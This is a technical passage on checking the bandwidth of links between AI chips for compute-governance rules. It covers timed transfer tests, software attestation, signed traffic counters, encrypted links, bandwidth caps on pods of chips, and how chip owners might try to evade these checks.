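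Manufacturers' figures can also change. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in September 2026 NVIDIA lowered the listed NVLink rate of its newest chip, Rubin, from 3,600 to 3,000 GB/s without announcing it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* describes the old figure as bidirectional. The new one presumably is too, which makes it 1,500 GB/s each way. A deadline based on the old figure would have required a rate 20% higher than the new listed rate.

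The host connection is usually much slower. *FlexLink* (Shen, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gives 128 GB/s for PCIe 5.0 with the usual 16 lanes, again counting both directions, so 64 GB/s each way. But some of NVIDIA's newer systems replace PCIe with a faster connection called NVLink-C2C. NVIDIA rates it at 900 GB/s for the GB200, a module with two Blackwell chips and one central processor. If that covers both directions and the chips share it equally, each chip gets 225 GB/s each way. The *FlexLink* figure for the GB200 comes to 200 GB/s each way per chip.

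| Per chip | Blackwell in a GB200 | Rubin in a Vera Rubin module |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, each way | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| Connection to the central processor, each way | about 225 GB/s | about 450 GB/s |
| Network, each way | 50 GB/s | 225 GB/s |
| Memory | 186 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,000 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |

The Rubin column uses NVIDIA's current specifications and the same assumptions about sharing and direction. Rubin also has an ordinary PCIe 5.0 connection, according to ServeTheHome.

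### What the links achieve in practice

Even an honest owner's chip won't quite reach the listed rate. In *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, one B200, a Blackwell chip, wrote data into another's memory at up to 672 GB/s, 75% of the nominal 900. When the receiving chip fetched the data instead, the rate was only 73 GB/s. Both rates reflect particular test settings, not hardware limits, but they show how much the software matters. At 73 GB/s, 100 gigabytes take 1.4 seconds, almost as long as over PCIe. A verifier should therefore specify the transfer program, or an honest owner with badly tuned software could appear to be cheating.

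PCIe also falls short of its nominal rate. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018) measured about 12.1 GB/s from a host to a chip over PCIe 3.0, which has a nominal rate of 16 GB/s. If PCIe 5.0 reached the same share of its nominal rate, it would carry about 49 GB/s. Using the nominal 64 GB/s for the owner's detour is therefore cautious.

### Why the verifier can't stream the data

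Suppose a verifier tried to test a Blackwell link the way FlashFlow tests a relay, with a 30-second flood of fresh random data. At 900 GB/s, the flood would come to 27 terabytes. FlashFlow also gives its measurers 2.84 times the expected capacity, so that they are not the bottleneck themselves. Here that would mean

2.84 × 900 GB/s = 2,556 GB/s, or about 2.6 terabytes per second.

A PCIe 5.0 connection supplies a fortieth of this bandwidth. The margin is mostly there to cope with the internet, and a short link between two chips may not need it. But even without the margin, the test would need 900 GB/s, which is 14 times what PCIe can supply. A verifier in another city with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need six hours to send the 27 terabytes. Sending a seed instead would not help, because the owner could give it to both chips, and each could then generate the data without using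 the link between them.

### Loading first and timing the crossing

The verifier can instead load the data slowly before the timed part of the test. If two Blackwell chips, A and B, connect to their host by PCIe 5.0, loading 100 gigabytes into A takes at least 100/64 = 1.56 seconds. The verifier then starts timing and asks a question that B can answer only by reading all of A's data. The data takes 100/900 = 0.11 seconds to reach B over the link between the chips, or 0.15 seconds at the measured 672 GB/s. Sending it through the host takes 1.56 seconds again, even if the host passes each piece on as soon as it arrives.

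This assumes that the verifier has filled B's memory, so that B can't hold a copy, and that no third machine answers for both chips.

The two routes differ enough in speed that the verifier doesn't need precise timing. Suppose the verifier's question and B's answer together spend 50 milliseconds on the internet, give or take 10. An honest answer would arrive after about 0.2 seconds, and one that relies on the host would take at least 1.6 seconds. A deadline of 0.8 seconds would separate them with a margin of hundreds of milliseconds either way. The verifier doesn't have to subtract the travel time, so the owner can't gain by delaying pings, whereas a prover can in Proof of Backhaul.

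The amount of data needed for a given gap is

S = gap ÷ (1/slow rate − 1/fast rate).

S needs to be only about 7 gigabytes for the transfer to take 0.1 seconds longer at 64 GB/s than at 900 GB/s. The remaining 93 gigabytes in the example increase the margin.

Timing errors matter more if the verifier wants to know the exact rate. If 100 gigabytes take 0.149 seconds, an error of up to 10 milliseconds either way puts the measured rate anywhere from 629 to 719 GB/s. A test like this can show that the chips have a link much faster than PCIe, but it would not reliably expose an owner who claimed 700 GB/s and had 650.

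### Detours that are nearly as fast

The deadline has to exclude the fastest other route the owner could use, which may not be PCIe. The table shows how long 100 gigabytes take at nominal rates:

| Detour | Rate of detour | Time by detour | Time by link | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, one network card | 50 GB/s | 2.00 s | 0.11 s | 1.89 s |
| Blackwell, PCIe 5.0 | 64 GB/s | 1.56 s | 0.11 s | 1.45 s |
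| Blackwell, NVLink-C2C | 225 GB/s | 0.44 s | 0.11 s | 0.33 s |
| Rubin, NVLink-C2C | 450 GB/s | 0.22 s | 0.07 s | 0.16 s |
| Blackwell, eight network cards | 400 GB/s | 0.25 s | 0.11 s | 0.14 s |

The NVLink-C2C detour works best for two chips that share a central processor. The eight network cards are a bigger problem because they can hide the cheating a verifier would care about most. Suppose B is really in a different server from A, and each server has eight GPUs with one card each. A can distribute its data to its seven neighbours over NVLink, all eight cards can send it to the other server at once, and B can collect it there. Shen and colleagues mention FuseLink, a system that already uses idle GPUs to relay traffic to several network cards.

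With the 50 milliseconds of travel time, this owner could answer after 0.3 seconds, well within the 0.8-second deadline. A deadline of 0.25 seconds would catch the owner, but an honest answer takes about 0.2 seconds, so the margin is only 50 milliseconds on each side. That is enough to absorb an error of 10 milliseconds, but not to allow for honest chips that run much below 672 GB/s.

More data would widen the gap in transfer time, but the chip's memory limits how much the test can use. A gap of 0.1 seconds between transfers at 400 and 900 GB/s requires 72 gigabytes, ten times as much as for PCIe. If the detour is as fast as the link, no amount of data can distinguish them.

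An owner can also make a slower link look faster by using it and a detour together. Shen and colleagues built software that does this for legitimate reasons and tested it on the H800, a version of the H100 whose NVLink is limited to 400 GB/s, or 200 each way. By moving 2–22% of the traffic to PCIe and network cards, they raised the bandwidth of group exchanges among eight chips by up to 27%. *Accelerating Intra-Node GPU-to-GPU Communication Through Multi-Path Transfers with CUDA Graphs* (2026) applies the same idea to transfers between two chips.

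If the verifier credited all the traffic to NVLink, the H800's owner could inflate the measured bandwidth by a factor of up to 1.27. The possible gain depends on how fast the other routes are compared with NVLink. For Blackwell with PCIe 5.0, it is at most 64/900, or 7%. A chip's PCIe and network traffic usually share one connection, so the owner can't add their rates together. Shen and colleagues expect the newer GB300 to separate them, and estimate its spare bandwidth at 33% of NVLink's.

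### Can the receiving chip keep up?

B also has to process the data as it arrives, because its memory is full. Published rates suggest that hashing would be far too slow for this. *GPU Accelerated Keccak (SHA3) Algorithm* (2019) cites earlier work that reached up to 3 GB/s with Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard. At that rate, hashing 100 gigabytes takes about 33 seconds, which would hide any difference between the routes.

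That result is old, and newer figures often measure something else. *VaultxGPU* (Fatunmbi and Gandhi, 2026) uses a GPU and the hash function BLAKE3 to fill storage for a blockchain. A job of size K=31 takes 45.4 seconds. If that means 2³¹ hashes, as is usual in such systems, the GPU computes about 47 million hashes per second. Each hash covers only a small input, and the time includes sorting and matching the results, so the chip's pure hashing rate must be higher.

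Counting instructions gives a better estimate of the limit. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that kept NVIDIA's A100 at 99% of its peak. Each of 221,184 threads ran a 428-instruction loop 100,000 times, and the run took 0.494 seconds, which is about 19 trillion instructions per second. The A100's NVLink carries 300 GB/s each way, so the chip can execute about 64 instructions for each byte that arrives.

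NVIDIA's figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on Blackwell implies about 40 trillion instructions per second, or 44 per byte at 900 GB/s. Based on the steps in its design, BLAKE3 needs roughly 12 per byte. Even if only half of the chip's capacity suits the logical operations in a hash, 22 instructions per byte would be available, so Blackwell should be able to hash at link speed with some capacity to spare.

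This is only an estimate, and ordinary software might not reach it. Ivanov and colleagues had to write their program in the chip's undocumented machine code to get close to the peak, and it ran more than twice as fast as the version NVIDIA's tools produced. A hash program slowed by that much could be too slow to keep up with the link.

A hash of A's data isn't a suitable answer, because A could compute the hash itself and send B only that. A question that combines both chips' data, such as their inner product, takes only a few instructions per byte to answer. B would have to read its own data at 900 GB/s while A's arrives, which is well within the 8,000 GB/s its memory can deliver. If the verifier paired the entries in a new random order for each question, B would have to read scattered numbers, which is much less efficient. Shuffling blocks of a few hundred bytes instead of single numbers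 would avoid most of the loss.

The verifier also needs the right answers, but it has no deadline. It chooses the data and the questions, so it can compute the answers in advance.

### Timing a program to see whether it has changed

So far, the timing only shows how fast the data reached B. Ivanov and colleagues use timing to find out what a GPU is running, a method known as software-based attestation. Their system, SAGE, doesn't need a secret key in the GPU. It works as follows:

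1. A verifier program on the same computer sends the GPU a function that uses all of its processing units and registers.
2. It also sends random challenges, so that the GPU can't prepare the answer.
3. The function computes a checksum over its own code, reading the code in an unpredictable order.
4. The verifier accepts if the checksum is correct and arrives on time.

A cheater who alters the function has to add instructions to produce the checksum of the original. Because the GPU is already fully busy, those instructions take extra time.

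In 100 runs on the A100, the function took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the 428-instruction loop, and the average rose to 0.4977 seconds. The fastest run they report for the altered version took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds above the limit.

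The experiment that detected a single instruction used this version, which left out one of SAGE's defences. A cheater could run an altered function while computing the checksum over an intact copy of the original elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the function has to keep rewriting parts of its own code. With that defence, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak because it kept waiting for new instructions, and a cheater might use the idle time.

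SAGE could help with a link test by confirming that B runs the verifier's program and nothing else. But its timing has to be much more precise than the link test's, where the routes differ by up to 1.45 seconds. The added instruction took only 3.6 milliseconds, while the internet delay in the example varied by 10 milliseconds. This is one reason the verifier program runs on the same computer as the GPU, in a protected area of an Intel processor. Ivanov and colleagues trust this area, and their threat model excludes physical attacks on the processor and the GPU chip.

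Helpers are also hard to detect because they can be so close. A short message takes about 2.5 microseconds from one B200 to another over NVLink and about 20 between servers, according to *Demystifying NVSHMEM*. SAGE's limit allows a delay of 2.3 milliseconds, so B could pass the challenge to another GPU of the same type and return its answer in time. For GPUs in the same computer, Ivanov and colleagues suggest checking them one after another, fastest first, while keeping those already checked busy. For GPUs elsewhere, they suggest shortening the run until the limit is smaller than the network delay. If the limit shrank in proportion to the run, the run would have to last less than 10 milliseconds to expose a helper with a round-trip delay of 40 microseconds.

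### How much working time the tests take

Most of the test's time goes to replacing what is in the chips' memory, because the crossing is so quick. A chip has to move 186 gigabytes over PCIe 5.0 three times, first to save its current work, then to load the random data, and finally to restore the work. Each move takes 2.9 seconds, so with about a second for questions, two chips lose roughly 10 seconds.

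That assumes the data arrives as fast as PCIe can take it. A verifier with a 10-gigabit connection would need five minutes to send the 372 gigabytes for both chips, and three hours to send 13.4 terabytes for a group of 72. An on-site machine supplying 400 GB/s could send the 13.4 terabytes in 34 seconds. Testing every pair would then take 71 rounds of 0.3 seconds each, adding 21 seconds, if the verifier can safely ask new questions about the same data, which nobody has proved.

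| Test | Time lost | Share of time, one test a day | Share of time, one test an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chips, machine on site | 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 72 chips, machine on site | 1 minute | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| 2 chips, 10-gigabit connection | 5 minutes | 0.35% | 8% |
| 72 chips, 10-gigabit connection | 3 hours | 12% | impossible |

Running SAGE as well would add about half a second per check. That hardly matters if the check runs once an hour, but it would matter if the verifier wanted a new check before every program. In one of Ivanov and colleagues' tests, the check took 757 million clock cycles, while the large matrix multiplication that followed took 215 million.

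The shares in the table cover only the chips under test. In a large training run, chips regularly wait for one another's results, so pausing two of them can soon stop thousands. Testing all the pairs during one pause would therefore waste much less computing time than pausing the run separately for each pair.

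## What must trusted hardware or inspection supply?

Trusted hardware or inspection must supply evidence that a connection is slow and evidence of which equipment produced an answer. A speed test can't supply either, because a prover can always answer late and a remote verifier can't see which equipment did the work. Proposals to keep groups of AI chips apart rely on inspectors, cameras and sealed devices for this evidence. Signed traffic counters and encrypted links could supply part of it instead. But the owner of the chips has physical access to the signing keys, and the reports that GPUs produce today contain little information about how chips are connected.

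### Why a slow answer proves so little

Suppose a Tor relay has a 1-gigabit connection, but its operator limits it to 100 megabits per second. If a FlashFlow team expects 100 Mbit/s, it reserves 295 Mbit/s of capacity for the test, measures 100 and accepts the result. That result fairly describes what the relay offers Tor, but the connection is ten times as fast, and the operator can remove the limit at any time by changing a setting.

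A timed challenge yields only a lower limit on capacity. A slow prover can't answer from data that hasn't arrived, but a fast one can work out when a slow one would have replied and send the same reply then.

Tor can mostly ignore deliberate underperformance. A relay operator who wants more traffic has no reason to look slow, so a poor result is decent evidence of a poor connection. But an owner whose chips must stay below a bandwidth cap does have a reason to look slow, so a poor result is almost no evidence that the connection between them is slow.

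The two kinds of limit also require different knowledge of the equipment. To establish a lower limit, the verifier needs to find only one route that carries the claimed rate. An upper limit is the sum of the capacities of all the routes, so the verifier has to know about every route. If an inspector finds two cables leading out of a group of chips that carry 1 gigabit per second each, but overlooks a third that carries 100, the inspector's upper limit will be 2 gigabits per second when the true capacity is 102, or 51 times as much.

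An inspector on site can at least measure the known routes. The inspector unplugs the owner's equipment, attaches their own sender and receiver, and sends more data than the route is supposed to carry. Because the inspector controls both machines, neither is deliberately slowed, so the highest rate they reach is the route's capacity at its present setting. The owner could still change the setting after the inspector leaves.

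### Groups of chips with a narrow way out

Rules that need an upper limit usually concern pods, which are groups of chips with fast links inside and a slow connection to everything else. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build such a limit into the hardware. In a "fixed set", each chip may exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod, and the chips should stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks its neighbours' cryptographic identities before exchanging data and connects to no more than a permitted number of them, which a regulator could raise or lower later. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the ways to enforce conditions on exported chips.

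Proposals differ enormously on how slow the outside connection should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an idea that came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megabit per second, which is 8,000 times lower. They calculate it from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

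1. For most of the training, Meta divided the chips into groups of 128, each working on its own share of the data. After every step, a group has to send out its gradients, which are its proposed corrections to all the parameters, and receive the average. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes each way every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s.
2. Newer methods need far less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that the groups could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which leaves 13.1 megabytes per second.
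3. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, the cap has to be around 131 kilobytes per second. They round it down to 125, which is 1 megabit per second.
4. A pod that only runs the finished model has to receive text and return text. At 40,000 tokens (word fragments) per second and 17 bits per token, it needs 85 kilobytes per second, so it fits under the cap.

The cap is only about 1.5 times what text requires. Scher and Thiergart present it as an illustration and acknowledge that images and video might not fit. But under their assumptions, the looser cap of 1 gigabyte per second would probably do little, since it is 76 times what the newer training methods would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

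With a cap this low, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The physical switch on the network equipment therefore allows 400 gigabits per second from time to time, perhaps every 48 hours. At that speed the model loads in 16 seconds, but a set of gradients could leave just as quickly. Exchanging gradients every 48 hours would mean about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went no further than 500. So raising the cap this briefly may do little harm at present. A switch that raised it only for incoming data would be safer.

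This equipment only works if people check it. Scher and Thiergart want random inspections, security cameras that show the position of the switches, and supervision of the cable supply, in case someone delivers cables that are faster than they look. They also suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter could carry enough data for training. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained billion-parameter models over 500 megabit-per-second connections.

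*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says governments could use physical inspection now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative.

### Keys and signed counters

If a chip holds a private key and the verifier has already recorded the matching public key, a valid signature shows that the chip took part. This solves some counting problems. If an owner declares 72 chips, the verifier can ask for signatures from 72 different keys. If the owner moves the same chips to a second site before the verifier tests it, the verifier will see the same keys again.

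However, chip B can still sign an answer that another machine computed. Preventing this would require B to run a fixed program that signs only results it calculated itself from data arriving at its link port. A signing key also doesn't measure traffic, so if the verifier checks only signatures, colluding chips can pass without sending even dummy data.

A signed counter is more informative. It records how many bytes pass through a port, and the chip signs each reading. If the counter rises by 9 terabytes between two readings 10 seconds apart, the port carried 900 GB/s on average.

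The NVLink counters in NVIDIA's H100 aren't suitable yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that NVIDIA designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they would be the weakest of the proposed metering designs against an owner who wants to cheat. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering, and widespread deployment would take another 4 years.

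Even with a perfect counter, an owner can raise the reading by having A send zeros to B all day. Whether this is cheating depends on what the owner claims. Zeros can show that the link carries 900 GB/s, because they take up as much of the link as any other data. But the reading is very weak evidence that the link spent the day on a particular training run. Tor is closer to the second case, because a relay is supposed to get credit for serving users.

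If every route out of a pod has a trustworthy counter, the sum of the readings is an upper limit on how much real data the pod sent, because dummy traffic can't lower a reading. The pod may have been able to send more than it did. For the Llama pod, text arriving at 85 kilobytes per second is 7.3 gigabytes a day. A full set of gradients is 810 gigabytes, so an incoming total near 7.3 gigabytes would rule out even one uncompressed exchange. But gradients compressed a hundredfold come to 8.1 gigabytes, about the same as a day's text.

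A port counter also doesn't identify what is at the other end of the cable. The owner could connect B's port to another chip and send dummy traffic from there, and the reading would look the same.

### Encrypted links and rate limiters

Encryption can establish which chips are exchanging data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a trusted component, the interlock, that sits on the only data path into and out of an accelerator. The interlocks set up a cluster in four main steps:

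1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each interlock asks an outside authority for permission and for the receiving chips' public keys. The permission can include a limit on bandwidth or time.
3. The interlock generates a random session key and sends it to the permitted receivers, encrypted so that only they can read it.
4. The receivers load the session key into their link hardware and use it to decrypt the data.

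A chip without the session key receives only noise. An authority that hands out the permissions therefore knows which chips can work together, even though it never sees the data. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which the interlocks look up one another's keys locally, but then the authority doesn't learn how the cluster is arranged.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take only about 3% of the chip's computing power, assuming about 75 operations for each byte. They would prefer dedicated circuits, mainly to avoid delays. If those circuits couldn't handle all the traffic, the interlock could authenticate random samples instead.

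The owner can still send dummy traffic, because zeros encrypt as easily as gradients. But if the counter includes only data that the receiver has authenticated, the owner can't inflate the reading by substituting an unknown chip for A. Encryption doesn't control which route the data takes. The owner could send the encrypted data over ordinary network cables, or to another building, and B would still decrypt it correctly, so the verifier has to time the route to find out whether it is fast.

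The larger weakness is that a few dishonest chips can undo the separation between pods. O'Gara and colleagues point out that compromised devices could pass averaged gradients from one pod to another. The owner might also send data through PCIe and the host computer, so that route needs encryption or a limit too. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a compromised receiver could also impersonate the sender, because all of a sender's receivers share one session key. Petrie and Aarne suggest having the sender occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent.

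Of these devices, only a rate limiter puts an upper limit on capacity. Dummy traffic is useless against it, because every dummy byte counts against the owner's allowance. It limits only the route it sits on, so someone still has to confirm that there is no other route.

The limiter's location also affects how soon it could be available. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing or reprogramming the network card, which a third party might be able to do without the chip's manufacturer. The card connects a chip to the wider cluster, so it is a sensible place to cap a pod's outside bandwidth, but NVLink traffic doesn't pass through it. Certifying an NVLink connection would probably require a component in or next to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in components would displace chips without them in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

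### Trusted hardware in Tor

Tor researchers have proposed trusted hardware both for the relay and for the machine that measures it. In each case, the hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing the program running inside it.

*ParTEETor* (King, Hoak and colleagues, 2024) puts the relay's program in a TEE. It builds on SGX-Tor (Kim, Han and colleagues), which used SGX, Intel's TEE, to stop operators from modifying Tor's code. SGX-Tor was designed for a network in which every relay has a TEE, while ParTEETor is for one in which only some do. In ParTEETor, the directory authorities check a relay's code when it joins and periodically afterward. The relay then reports its own bandwidth, and the authorities use that report instead of a scan.

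This prevents the simple lie in which an operator changes the program to report a larger number. A client is fully protected only if all three relays in its circuit have TEEs. If a random fraction p of relays have TEEs, then p³ of circuits are fully covered, so about 80% of relays need TEEs to cover half of the circuits. In a simulation based on the 6,356 relays listed in February 2023, King and colleagues found that 44% of relays would be enough if fast relays were the most likely to adopt TEEs.

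The simulation counts covered circuits and doesn't test attempts to inflate bandwidth. This omission matters because a protected program reports the traffic it receives, which the operator still controls. King and colleagues treat the relay's operating system as untrusted, yet every packet passes through it. An operator could run a client on the same machine and send dummy traffic through the relay without using the internet connection.

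A server running 100 relays could give each one in turn the 10-second burst it needs, which would take less than 17 minutes every five days. Each of the 100 signed reports would accurately record its relay's burst, but together they could make the server's capacity look up to 100 times larger than it is. Nobody seems to have tried this against ParTEETor. The authorities could make it harder by counting only traffic with independent relays, as PeerFlow does, or by keeping an outside test.

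SmarTor instead protects the measurer. Volunteers run the measuring program inside SGX, so nobody has to trust them. A smart contract, a program run jointly by a blockchain's computers, combines the results and replaces the directory authorities. In its developers' evaluation, the prototype measured relays more reliably and precisely than Tor's existing system. It runs on Ethereum, so its cost depends on the price of Ethereum's currency. SmarTor also keeps the old kind of test, so a relay that recognises the test traffic can still serve it well and drop all other traffic.

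For a link between two chips, SmarTor's approach would mean placing a sealed measuring machine next to them. The owner couldn't tamper with its clock, and the verifier would no longer have to allow for internet delays. But the machine would still time whatever equipment the owner had plugged into it. ParTEETor's approach would mean putting a protected counter in the chip, which is closer to what the verifier needs, provided the counter sits where the data physically crosses the link.

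### What a GPU's report says about its links

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how this works on the H100. NVIDIA builds secret keys into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware with a valid signature. It then produces a signed report, and a program in a TEE on the host's CPU checks it. The report is evidence that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not that the chip has a fast link to a particular neighbour.

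Published accounts of what newer chips can do are inconsistent. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that GPUs' protected mode doesn't yet support work spread over several GPUs, a claim it takes from earlier work. But in April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that the H100 could encrypt its PCIe traffic, and that NVIDIA had suggested encryption might also be possible for NVLink on Blackwell but had given no public details. So the 2026 statement isn't reliable evidence about the newest machines.

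A report on the layout of a whole cluster is harder to produce, because no single component can detect every connection. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a host computer can detect its own PCIe and network connections, while a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly attached to it. A verifier could collect a signed list of neighbours from each component and combine the lists. If A and B both list switch S, and S lists both of them, there is a path from A to B through S.

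Such a map could support a claim that a connection exists, but it would be much weaker evidence that no other connection exists, because an undeclared device without a key would not sign any list. O'Gara and colleagues still consider remote attestation of a fixed set an open research question. They also ask how an owner could replace broken chips, as large clusters regularly require, without letting in unauthorised ones.

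### Owners who can open the case

All of these reports depend on keys that the chips' owner can't extract, even with physical access to the chips. In 2025, academic researchers showed that physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment can be enough to obtain the keys that current processors use to sign attestation reports. There had already been a series of attacks on Intel's SGX, some using only software. King and colleagues assume that a relay's TEE keeps its contents safe, which is a strong assumption when the attacker may own the relay.

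Anyone with a key extracted from a chip can sign any report in that chip's name, including reports of traffic that never crossed a link. A secure key in the GPU may not help much if the program that checks the GPU's report runs on a central processor whose own key has leaked. A manufacturer can fix some weaknesses with new firmware, but not those that come from how the hardware is built.

Petrie and Aarne would put the chip and its trusted component in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure permanently shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example by erasing its keys or destroying the chip. They think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, but they find it hard to estimate what this would cost per chip.

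They consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what has already happened, because an owner who breaks into many enclosures can expect an inspector to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the same standard and compares it with the inspection of nuclear sites. The argument works best when cheating requires many altered chips. If the owner has altered 26 chips in a pod of 128, an inspector who examines 10 at random has a 91% chance of picking at least one of them. If the owner needs to alter only one chip to form a bridge to another pod, the chance falls to 8%, and the inspector would have to examine the whole pod to be sure of finding it.

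### Checking a signed report against a timed test

A signed counter and a timed test can expose some of each other's errors. Suppose the verifier has loaded 100 gigabytes of fresh random data into chip A and filled chip B's memory with other data, as in the test for two Blackwell chips. The verifier takes signed readings from the counters on all of B's ports, asks its question, waits up to 0.8 seconds for an answer, and takes the readings again.

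| B's answer | Counter on the link from A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On time | Up by 100 gigabytes or more | The link carried the data |
| On time | Hardly changed | B had a copy, the data took another route, or another machine answered |
| Late | Up by 100 gigabytes or more | The link is slow, B computed slowly, or the owner delayed the answer |
| Late | Hardly changed | The link carried very little, for whatever reason |

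The second row is the most useful because the shortcuts that defeat a remote test leave the link idle, and a trustworthy counter on the link then shows no traffic. If the data came through the host computer, the PCIe counter would have risen instead.

An owner might try to fix the reading by keeping a copy of the data at B and having A send 100 gigabytes of zeros during the test. Both checks would succeed, but the link would have carried 100 gigabytes in less than 0.8 seconds, which is more than 125 GB/s. The owner would have hidden some spare memory at B but would not have faked any bandwidth.

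The timed test can also catch faults in the report. Encrypted data that takes a slow detour still has valid signatures but arrives late. Data also arrives late on a link that has deteriorated since the last inspection, or on one whose counter reads too high because of a programming error.

The two checks are not independent, however. An owner who has extracted B's key can forge the readings, and the timed test then has all its old weaknesses, including its vulnerability to a copy at B. Making the copy adds almost no work to the attack. Against such an owner, the verifier depends on intact seals and on an inspector who has confirmed which machine is B and what is connected to it.

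If the keys are sound, counters are most useful between tests. A test shows that the link was fast for about a second, but the counter keeps running. If an owner claims a training run moved an average of 300 GB/s over the link, the reading should rise by about 1,080 terabytes an hour. A smaller rise contradicts the claim. A matching rise shows that the link sustained that throughput, but not that the traffic belonged to the training run.
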